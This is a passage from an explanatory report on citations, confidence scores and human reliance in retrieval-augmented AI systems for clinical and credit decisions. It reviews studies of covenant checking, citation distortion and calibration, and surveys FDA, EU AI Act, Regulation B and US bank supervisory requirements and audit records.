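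Hall and Eiers then trained small models to translate each covenant into a logical formula, which a program called a solver applies to the figures. With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 94.8% accuracy overall, compared with 79.1% for the Llama model answering directly. The formulas can also check other models' answers. They caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the errors, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers.

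The method also lets the system abstain without a confidence score. Two separately trained models produced equivalent formulas for 132 covenants, and 98.4% of those answers were correct. Accuracy was 38.4% for the other 11, where the formulas differed, so the system should send such covenants to an analyst.

These results come from simpler covenants than many lenders use. Hall and Eiers kept only clauses that two language models had interpreted identically, and used those interpretations as the correct answers. One of the two models was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which answered 97% of questions correctly without a formula, so the test may favour it. Accuracy with formulas fell to 88.8% on the 27 covenants with changing dates or conditions, a category that would include the Compass agreement.

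The test also supplied the figures, so it did not measure whether a system could find the right ones. A solver given last year's EBITDA of 210 would correctly calculate 3.43 and report a breach. The formula makes the calculation reliable and easy to inspect, but the analyst still needs a citation to the right cell and period.

### Citations in longer financial answers

*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of support for answers that compare two companies' quarterly reports: the relevant paragraphs, a program for any calculation, and the financial concepts involved. Experts had marked all three for 1,008 questions. When GPT-4o wrote its answer and support together, 47% of the paragraphs it cited were ones the experts had marked, and it cited 75% of the marked paragraphs. Only 26% of its programs ran without an error.

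The citation score can be too low, because a company may report the same figure in several places and the experts may have marked only one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably write far more working code, but the kinds of error are still relevant. For example, some answers used mismatched units because the unit appeared only in a table header. A citation to a cell therefore needs to include the header that gives its unit.

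Adding supporting evidence after writing the answer worked about as well as writing both together. GPT-4o's combined score for citation precision and recall was 55.5 when it added the evidence afterward and 53.3 when it wrote both together. As with medical citations, a good score does not show that the model used the cited evidence to produce its answer.

A low error rate per claim can still leave many documents with errors. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos for investors from official company documents, then checked 77,272 claims against the same documents. The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each system's claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim.

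Errors tended to cluster in the same memos. OpenAI's Codex made about 63 claims per memo, of which 1.77% were contradicted. If those errors had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, and those memos averaged three errors each. An analyst who finds one error in a Codex memo therefore has good reason to check the rest of it.

About a third of the errors from Codex were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. One memo stated three times that Home Depot had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release reported a 0.8% increase. Such a statement looks like careful abstention and gives the analyst no citation to check. A system that reports a figure as missing should list the documents and periods it searched.

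Human reviewers checked a sample of the contradictions that the automatic checker had found and agreed with 94% of them. The paper leaves blank the results of its audit of claims that the checker had marked as verified, so it does not show how many errors the checker missed. The memos were written for investors, whereas a credit memo would put more weight on loan terms, collateral and the ability to repay.

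### Confidence and abstention on financial documents

A model can give the same wrong figure each time it answers a question. In *Confidently Wrong*, three models with eight or nine billion parameters answered FinQA questions from excerpts that already contained the evidence. When a model's eight extra answers all matched its original one, the answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time. In 27% to 38% of these errors, the model had left out a required figure, for example because it used the wrong line or period. Most of the others were calculation or sign errors.

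A probe trained on the models' internal states ranked these unanimous answers better (AUROC 0.70 to 0.77) than token probabilities or the models' own judgments did (at most 0.62). If reviewers checked the 20% of all Qwen answers that the probe scored as most likely to be wrong, they would catch 45% of the errors, versus 20% if they checked the same number at random. But a probe trained on one set of financial questions did much worse on another.

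*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, whose authors include researchers at JPMorgan, measures the share of questions a system could answer without review while keeping errors below a chosen limit. With a 5% limit and a single threshold for all five models, that share was close to zero on every question set. Results for individual models varied widely. With a trained probe, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer about half the questions about charts. On English financial documents, none of the three scoring methods in this comparison let any model answer more than about 10%.

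The researchers also replaced the charts with random images and examined the answers whose first token did not change. On the broadest set of questions, only 42% of these answers were correct, but the models reported an average confidence of 91%. A probe trained to detect whether a model was using the image gave these answers 49%. These results are evidence about whether a model used its source, which most financial tests do not measure. However, an answer can keep its first token and still change later.

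### What financial institutions have disclosed

Hall and Eiers cite a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which 86% of responding financial firms used AI. That figure covers AI in general, so it does not show how many firms use RAG or how they display sources.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype from an internship at Erste Bank in Austria. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted 36 rules from the bank's lending policy and checked each loan application against them. For each rule, the system gives a verdict and a justification based on evidence in the application. It can also report that information is missing or that a person needs to review the case.

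On 11 real applications, the prototype flagged 11 of 13 known policy exceptions (departures from the rules that the bank must record). It detected one of the other two but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. It missed the other because the application listed covenants from a previous loan, and the model could not determine whether they applied to the new one. Even an accurate quotation from that list might have described the wrong loan. Voboril says the system tends to raise too many alarms. The report gives no false-alarm rate because an expert examined only selected findings.

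The German central bank has to decide whether securities qualify as collateral. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) tested models that read the entire prospectus and return most of the extracted values with an exact quotation. The better model had 91% precision, so about one in eleven of the securities it accepted was ineligible. The researchers also checked the extracted values, because a model can reach the correct verdict from a wrong value. For example, a principal amount must be fixed, so a model that extracts the wrong fixed amount will still reach the correct verdict on that criterion.

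The evidence is thinner in finance than in medicine. Kim and colleagues' medical experts judged every stage for 200 questions, while the Erste Bank test had 11 applications and only a partial expert review. Most of the financial studies supplied the right document in advance, so they did not test the search. None of them tested exposure summaries, or used planted words or altered facts to test whether a model's citations were faithful.

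### Reading confidence and default probability

Erste Bank's policy documents set a permitted probability of default for each group of customers. This is the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to meet its debts within a set period, often a year. A system that checks applications against such a policy may therefore handle both this probability and a very different one, extraction confidence, which is the probability that the system read a value correctly. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on estimating credit risk with language models, which is a different task from reading figures accurately.

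| | Extraction confidence | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The value matches the document | The borrower will default |
| How to test it | Compare values with the documents | Follow many borrowers over the period |
| What a high score means | The reading is probably right | The borrower is risky |
| What might change it | A blurred scan | Falling earnings |

Suppose a loan application gives a default probability of 2%, and the system is 98% confident that it read the figure correctly. If the screen shows only the borrower's name and "98%", an analyst could mistake this for the chance that the borrower will not default, which is also 98%. A blurred scan might lower the system's confidence to 70%, and the borrower would then appear much riskier even though its finances had not changed.

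A covenant check can cause a similar confusion. A system that correctly copies last year's EBITDA, 210, might display "Leverage 3.43, breach, 99%". The 99% is justified if it refers only to reading the number correctly, which does not establish that the system chose the right column. An analyst could easily read it as the probability of a breach, or even of default. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends testing confidence at the level where people will use it, such as a field, table or document.

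*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) points out that a model can assign high probabilities to the characters it outputs even when it copies text that scanning has already corrupted. Besides these probabilities, the paper's method uses image quality, the value's position on the page and the agreement between two separate extractions.

The two probabilities can be connected, but only through a calculation. Suppose a system gives a 90% probability that 240 is the right EBITDA figure and 10% that it is 210. If the bank's credit model estimates a default probability of 2% at a leverage of 3.0 and 5% at 3.43, the combined estimate is

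$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 2.3\%$$

An analyst who sees only "90%" cannot tell what the estimated risk is or which figure is in doubt. Labels such as "Correct EBITDA figure: 90%" and "Default within one year: 2.3%" would distinguish confidence in a figure from the risk of default. The labels also matter when a bank refuses a loan, because the bank could not cite uncertainty about a scanned page as a reason in an adverse-action notice.

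## How people use citations and confidence scores

Citations and confidence scores prevent errors only if they change what people do with an answer. A good display makes a doctor more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong answers is called over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is called under-reliance.

### Why more trust is not enough

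In an invented example, a hospital's system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and the hospital tries three ways of displaying the answers.

| Display | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Answers handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60 | 8 | 68% | 72% |
| Display A | 72 | 16 | 88% | 76% |
| Display B | 72 | 4 | 76% | 88% |

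Display A would score highest in a survey of trust. It also raises the share of answers that users handle correctly (by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one), because most of the answers are right. But users accept twice as many wrong answers as before. An experiment that measured only trust would rank display B below display A, even though display B is much safer.

Counting accepted answers has a weakness too, because a doctor may accept an answer they already agreed with. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, therefore use two measures, devised by Schemmer and colleagues, that count only decisions the advice could have changed:

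$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to the right advice}}{\text{person wrong at first, advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept their own right answer}}{\text{person right at first, advice wrong}}$$

Ideally, both scores would be 100%. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. This is the extreme form of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and look for less evidence oneself. Researchers were studying this bias long before language models existed.

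### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The chatbot answered without retrieval, and software then added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got links picked at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

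The study's figures only weakly support the abstract's claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. In the regression, citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but making them random reduced that gain by 0.268. The remaining gain of 0.126 points could easily be due to chance. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are.

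In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) provide stronger evidence that people overlook bad references. They randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to see different versions of nine search answers collected from Google's AI Overviews. Reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one link with a broken or irrelevant one lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Since only one link per answer changed, the result does not show that people would accept a list of entirely irrelevant links.

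Both studies found small effects, and neither measured whether people relied on the right answers. Li and Aral also found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree, so the effect may be smaller for clinicians and analysts.

### How often people check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants moved the mouse over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. They probably read a source for even fewer answers, since hovering revealed only the link's address. More people checked a citation at least once when they saw five per answer (59 of 101) than when they saw one (24 of 96).

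Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Even with that task, the highest hover and click rates were only about 22% and 12%, both for ChatGPT. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including with systems whose references were less accurate. Twelve students are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the larger study also found little checking.

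Readers who don't check citations against their sources will miss many distortions. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations in 112,000 answers from ten search-connected models and found that 30.6% distorted their source. The average answer had nearly seven citations, so about two would be distortions.

Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. The most likely explanation is that doubt led them to check, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. If checking had taught people to distrust the chatbot, their trust in later answers should have fallen after they came across a random citation, but it did not change significantly.

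*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured both what people did and what they felt. In it, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The chatbot's answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as display A does. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones, as display B does.

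The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so many of the links led to real pages. A real page can contain the right answer even when the chatbot's answer is wrong, so a user who reads the page can catch the error. In an earlier study by the same team, people relied less on wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information.

### What people infer about a model's confidence

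*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with people's estimates of how likely that answer was to be right. The 301 participants saw the model's explanation but not its probability. The models (versions of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) answered without retrieval.

The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. Their estimates were also less well calibrated, and were usually too high on multiple-choice questions. The explanations did not convey the uncertainty reflected in the models' probabilities.

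In a second experiment, the wording of explanations strongly affected participants' confidence. Explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose with the certainty expressed. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase stating its confidence.

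Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can find a better one, and most of these participants had no expertise in the subjects. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to those questions. A pharmacist who can look up the drug label might benefit more. Because the matching was simulated from existing ratings, nobody in the study used a model whose wording consistently reflected its confidence.

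Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting in answers. In one group of 817 people, green meant that Google had probably found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points compared with plain answers. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours.

The experiment cannot establish the abstract's conclusion that revealing a model's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low, because no group saw green alone. The researchers also chose the colours by checking claims against sources, not by measuring the model's confidence. Because participants rated each answer as a whole, the results do not show whether they doubted only the orange claims, which would have been appropriate. They also spent about five seconds less on each answer, so the colours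 did not make them read more carefully.

Participants did not see a percentage in either experiment. A figure such as 90% is more precise than "somewhat sure", but users could still misunderstand what it refers to.

### Experiments with clinicians

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a retrieval-augmented system with citations, on Llama 4 Scout and tested it with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

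Overall, the physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Both rates differed greatly depending on whether the sources seemed to support CORA's answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
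|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians relied more on CORA when a source seemed to support its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They had good reason to consider support, since on questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when most did not. The danger is that a source can seem to support a wrong answer. In 15 of 23 such cases, the physician gave up a correct answer.

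The study does not prove that the citations caused this. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive sources, and a physician who finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it. Physicians were told to keep the two judgments separate, but that is hard to do. The bottom row of the table also contains only 48 decisions. Because every physician saw both the answer and its sources, the study cannot show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations.

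Physicians lost more correct answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. They failed to adopt 61 correct answers from CORA, and gave up 17 correct answers of their own when it was wrong. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. This is weak support for always copying such a system, because these were exam-style questions with a single best answer. If CORA were less accurate on real patients, over-reliance would cause more errors and under-reliance fewer.

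Physicians in the experiment had to rate every source before giving a final answer, and they still missed most of the wrong answers that appeared to have support. Physicians in a clinic would probably look at the sources less closely.

A study without retrieval or citations found that clinicians often accepted wrong AI advice even though they trusted it less than correct advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and 9 physicians judge AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants trusted these less, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 50% of them. They also rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. They learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right, so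 they could have noticed that the AI was wrong more than half the time. The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the participants would have made anyway.

Reviews of medical AI, including systems other than language models, describe clinicians relying on AI both too much and too little. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that incorrect recommendations substantially lowered clinicians' performance, and that clinicians often could not reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones. Explanations had mixed effects. Of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 10 described over-reliance or related biases, while others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing errors.

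Under-reliance also appeared in routine care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinicians ignored many helpful recommendations. They reported losing confidence in the tool when its responses did not fit the case. A display that raises many false alarms could also cause under-reliance, because users may stop paying attention before an important warning appears.

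These results may not carry over to credit analysts. About a tenth of Li and Aral's participants worked in business or finance, but they rated answers about public issues such as inflation and gun control, not loan documents. An analyst checking a covenant can recalculate the ratio from the cited figures, which is a more reliable check than judging whether a medical source seems to support an answer. The check fails if the analyst verifies the arithmetic but not the period the figures cover, as in the example where last year's EBITDA produced a false breach.

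### The burden of verification

A list of sources leaves the user to find the relevant passage, understand it and compare it with the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that users must do this work after the system has given them a convenient answer, and that they may lack the time, language skills, expertise or journal access to do it. The visible citations may then act as a "stopping cue", suggesting that somebody has already checked the answer. The paper distinguishes nominal traceability, where a route to the evidence exists, from effective traceability, where the intended user can follow that route with reasonable effort. For example, a link to a paywalled journal article provides only nominal traceability.

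The argument about effort is persuasive and consistent with the low rates of checking. The evidence that citations act as a cue to stop reading is mixed. Li and Aral's participants spent about six seconds longer on answers with references than on answers without them, so the links did not simply end their reading. But the extra time was concentrated in the first three of the nine answers, and people who use a tool every day may read more like participants did on the later ones.

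Designers have proposed putting the evidence next to the claim to make checking easier. *HoT* (2025) tested a version of this with 63 students, who checked a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The model retrieved no documents and instead highlighted the facts it had used in the question. With highlights, students took nearly 25% less time and correctly judged 84% of the right answers, up from 79%. But the highlights also made wrong answers more convincing, as display A does, and students correctly judged only 55% of them.

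Quotations beside claims could have the same effect in a clinical tool, because a doctor may not notice what a genuine quotation leaves out. Zhang and colleagues tested whether guideline quotations supported the claims, but not how doctors would use the quotations.

In *Evidotes*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) placed research papers and other patients' stories beside individual claims for 17 people with chronic illnesses. Compared with their usual browsing, participants' average satisfaction with the information rose from 3.2 to 4.6, and the emotional toll they reported fell from 3.4 to 1.9. In preparatory sessions, the researchers noticed that five other patients valued links to scientific sources but did not follow them, so showing the evidence beside the claim is a sensible response. The study measured how people felt about the information but did not measure whether they relied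 on the right claims.

Another proposal is to show conflicts between sources, for example by displaying the old and new metformin labels side by side with their dates instead of choosing one without comment. The closest evidence comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, who found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. These contradictions arose naturally in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so other features of those three may have contributed. Li and Aral also used orange highlighting to mark conflicting evidence, but they measured trust and willingness to share an answer, not whether people rejected false claims.

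Confidence scores for each claim would direct attention to the doubtful parts of a long answer. Li and Aral used colours in a similar way, but based them on their own checks. Steyvers and colleagues tested wording about confidence in whole answers. Neither study tested whether an analyst who sees 40% beside a debt figure and 99% beside the other claims would check the debt figure. Scores for individual claims would also not reveal omissions, such as the missing context that Wong and colleagues found in accurate but misleading medical answers.

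A hospital or bank could test a display before adopting it by giving staff a mix of right and wrong answers, randomly varying the display, and recording their decisions before and after they see each answer. Some of the wrong answers should cite sources that seem to support them, such as an outdated drug label or last year's accounts. Errors should be about as common as they are in the real system, because people who see errors in half the cases may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

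## What regulators require to be explained

Regulators did not write the main rules on clinical and credit decisions with RAG in mind. Each rule is meant to inform a particular reader, and these readers need different information.

| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | The clinician | The basis of a recommendation | Current, not binding |
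| EU AI Act, medical devices | The hospital and its staff | How to interpret and oversee the system | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, consumer credit | The lender, and in some cases the applicant | The same, plus the main elements of a decision | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| US Regulation B | The applicant | The specific reasons for a refusal | In force |
| US model-risk guidance | The bank | Whether a model works, and its limits | Current, not binding, excludes generative AI |

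### Independent review by a clinician

US law treats software that supports medical decisions as a medical device unless it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgment without directing it. The fourth requires that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (version of 29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Software that fails any of them is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

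A tool that answers the metformin question could be exempt. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software recommends how to use a drug in line with the current version of its approved label. An answer based on the pre-2016 metformin label would not fit that example, even if it cited the label accurately. The FDA also suggests identifying guidelines by date or version, details that many citations leave out.

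Two of the agency's examples show that listing sources may not be enough to meet the fourth criterion. One program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It meets the criterion because it gives the doctor the full study reports, an account of how the developer selected the studies, a summary of each study's strength, and the label's warnings. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or the warnings, or identify the best-matching studies. A RAG tool that cites paywalled papers without indicating which ones fit the patient is more like the depression program.

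The FDA also wants the doctor to see how the recommendation applies to the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. If the record doesn't show whether a patient already takes metformin, pointing that out would help the doctor see this more than adding another reference would.

Influence scores have a smaller role. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the doctor cannot see which key variables influenced its recommendations. Scores for retrieved passages would not show this, since they measure how much the drug label mattered, not how much the patient's age or eGFR did. Scores for items in the patient's record would come closer to showing it. Most of the FDA's other recommendations concern grounds that a doctor can check, whether or not the model used them.

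A confidence score of 90% gives the doctor nothing to review. The FDA recommends describing the results of validation studies, including patient groups in which performance is untested or varies widely, and a hospital could report calibration there. The FDA also recommends describing the data behind the algorithm, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their patients. This is harder, because a developer who builds on a commercial language model usually can't describe its training data. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the revision doesn't address, so it is unclear how much detail would be enough.

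Software that supports time-critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption, even if it displays its sources. The FDA reasons that clinicians making these decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The 2026 revision moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington notes that the agency still has not clarified which decisions are time-critical.

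The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to let doctors do, not what they actually do with it. The FDA discusses automation bias, warns against information overload and says that some developers may need usability tests. But a tool could meet the criterion even if its users rarely opened the sources, and the studies of citation checking suggest that many users would not open them.

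### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. They also include AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals, unless it is used to detect fraud. The covenant check on a company such as Compass Diversified is outside the credit category, which covers only individuals.

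None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for assessing systems. The National Law Review reports that the date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some AI Act duties where product law already provides equivalent protection, so the duties that apply to medical devices in 2028 may be narrower than those in the Act today.

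Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system.

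A list of sources helps an overseer check one answer, but it doesn't describe the system's limitations. A confidence score could help an overseer interpret an answer if the instructions stated what the score predicts and how well it performed on cases like the hospital's. Without that information, the score could encourage the automation bias that overseers are supposed to resist. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. An influence score could be one, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method.

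Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation makes based on output from most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes consumer credit. Medical devices become high-risk by a different route, so a patient whose doctor used an AI device does not get this right merely because the device is high-risk. The postponement of the duties on providers does not obviously extend to Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

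The applicant can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. A lender might reply that the system extracted income and debts from the applicant's documents and drafted a recommendation, and that a loan officer refused the loan because repayments would take up too much of the applicant's income. Influence scores, confidence scores and lists of passages explain neither the system's role nor the officer's decision, although the lender might need influence tests to check that its account of the system's role is true.

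### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a consumer who is refused credit to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. Companies with revenue above $1 million can also get written reasons if they ask within 60 days. The regulation expressly bars lenders from saying only that they acted on their "internal standards or policies" or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, both explanations that a RAG system could easily produce.

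A citation to the policy is not enough. In a hypothetical example, a bank's lending policy limits debt payments to 43% of income and requires at least a year in the current job. A RAG system checks three applicants against the policy and cites the same section each time.

| Applicant | Debt payments as a share of income | Time in current job | Passage cited | Decision | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
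| Ana | 30% | 4 years | Lending policy, section 4 | Approved | – |
| Ben | 51% | 4 years | Lending policy, section 4 | Refused | Debt payments too high for income |
| Carla | 30% | 3 months | Lending policy, section 4 | Refused | Too short a time in current job |

All three citations are correct, but the same passage is cited for an approval and two refusals, so it cannot be the reason Ben was refused. He was refused because of a fact about him that the policy makes relevant. If he knew this fact, he could try to pay off some debt before applying again, or point out that the bank had counted a loan he had already repaid. He could not tell from a reference to section 4 that he should do either.

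Context attribution on the policy has the same weakness. Deleting section 4 might change the answer for all three applicants, which would give the section a high score every time. Scores for Ben's own documents would be more informative, but a high score for his whole credit report would not identify which of its many facts mattered. The bank could test facts by changing one at a time. If the system recommends approval when Ben's debt payments fall to 40% of his income and everything else stays the same, the debt ratio made the difference.

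A confidence score is even further from a reason. "Refused with 94% confidence" leaves out what the bank found wrong with the application.

The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Faithfulness therefore matters more here than under the FDA's criterion, which lets a doctor rely on any good grounds. Suppose a model recommends refusing Ben because of his debts, then writes that his employment history is too short. The notice would be wrong even if his employment history did fall short of the bank's policy, because the bank refused him over his debts. Writing explanations after the decision therefore creates a legal risk as well as a technical one.

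A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by not using the language model to make the decision. If the model only extracts the figures and fixed rules apply the bank's policy to them, the rule that an applicant fails is the reason for the denial, and the bank doesn't need to explain the model's internal workings. The bank still has to check the extracted figures, because a misread payslip would produce a specific but false reason.

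### Guidance for banks

In April 2026, the US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it would cover a model that estimates default probabilities but not the calculation of a leverage ratio. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

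Despite the exclusion, the agencies expect banks to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for any tool outside the guidance's scope, including RAG. But the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

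A probe or recalibration formula that estimates the probability of an error uses statistics to turn data into a number, so it arguably fits the guidance's definition of a model, even though the language model it monitors does not. A bank that applied the guidance to such a score would compare it with real outcomes, as researchers do when they test calibration, and watch for deterioration. An untested score would fall short, and so would a list of sources, because neither shows how often the system is right.

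Examiners now have a separate document for generative AI, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November. The title is the OCC's new name for AI, following an executive order. The document's central idea is that controls could grow stricter as the consequences of failure increase, however sophisticated the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. On that approach, a RAG tool would need less control when drafting a credit memo for an analyst than when approving loans.

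The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it indicates what examiners may ask about. Explainability and provenance are among the factors a bank may use to classify risk. The framework acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain, but existing legal obligations still apply. A bank therefore cannot use the exclusion in the April guidance to excuse a vague refusal notice. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published similar material, including questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

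### What an audit record has to hold

An investigator may look at an answer months after a doctor or analyst acted on it, when the documents and the model have both changed. A citation's link may open a newer version of a drug label than the one the system used. A usable record has to preserve what the system had when it answered.

| Item | What to keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The question, the patient or borrower data supplied, the user and the time | Whether the system had the relevant facts |
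| Documents | An identifier, version and effective date for each source, with the old versions archived | Whether the index held the current label or contract |
| Search | The queries, settings, index version, and candidates with their similarity scores | Whether the search missed the right passage or the reranker dropped it |
| Passages | The exact text, in the order the model received it | Whether file conversion or splitting damaged the text |
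| Prompt | The complete input, including hidden instructions | Whether the system asked for citations or allowed abstention |
| Model | The exact version and generation settings | Which model to test again |
| Output | The original answer, its citations and any later edits | Whether other software changed the answer |
| Confidence | The score, the method, the recalibration version and the threshold | Why the system answered instead of abstaining |
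| Decision | What the screen showed, and what the user did | Whether a person accepted, changed or rejected the answer |

Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework extends data governance to prompts, outputs, embeddings (the vectors used in dense search) and logs. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations using them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application, probably including passages retrieved from the applicant's file, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

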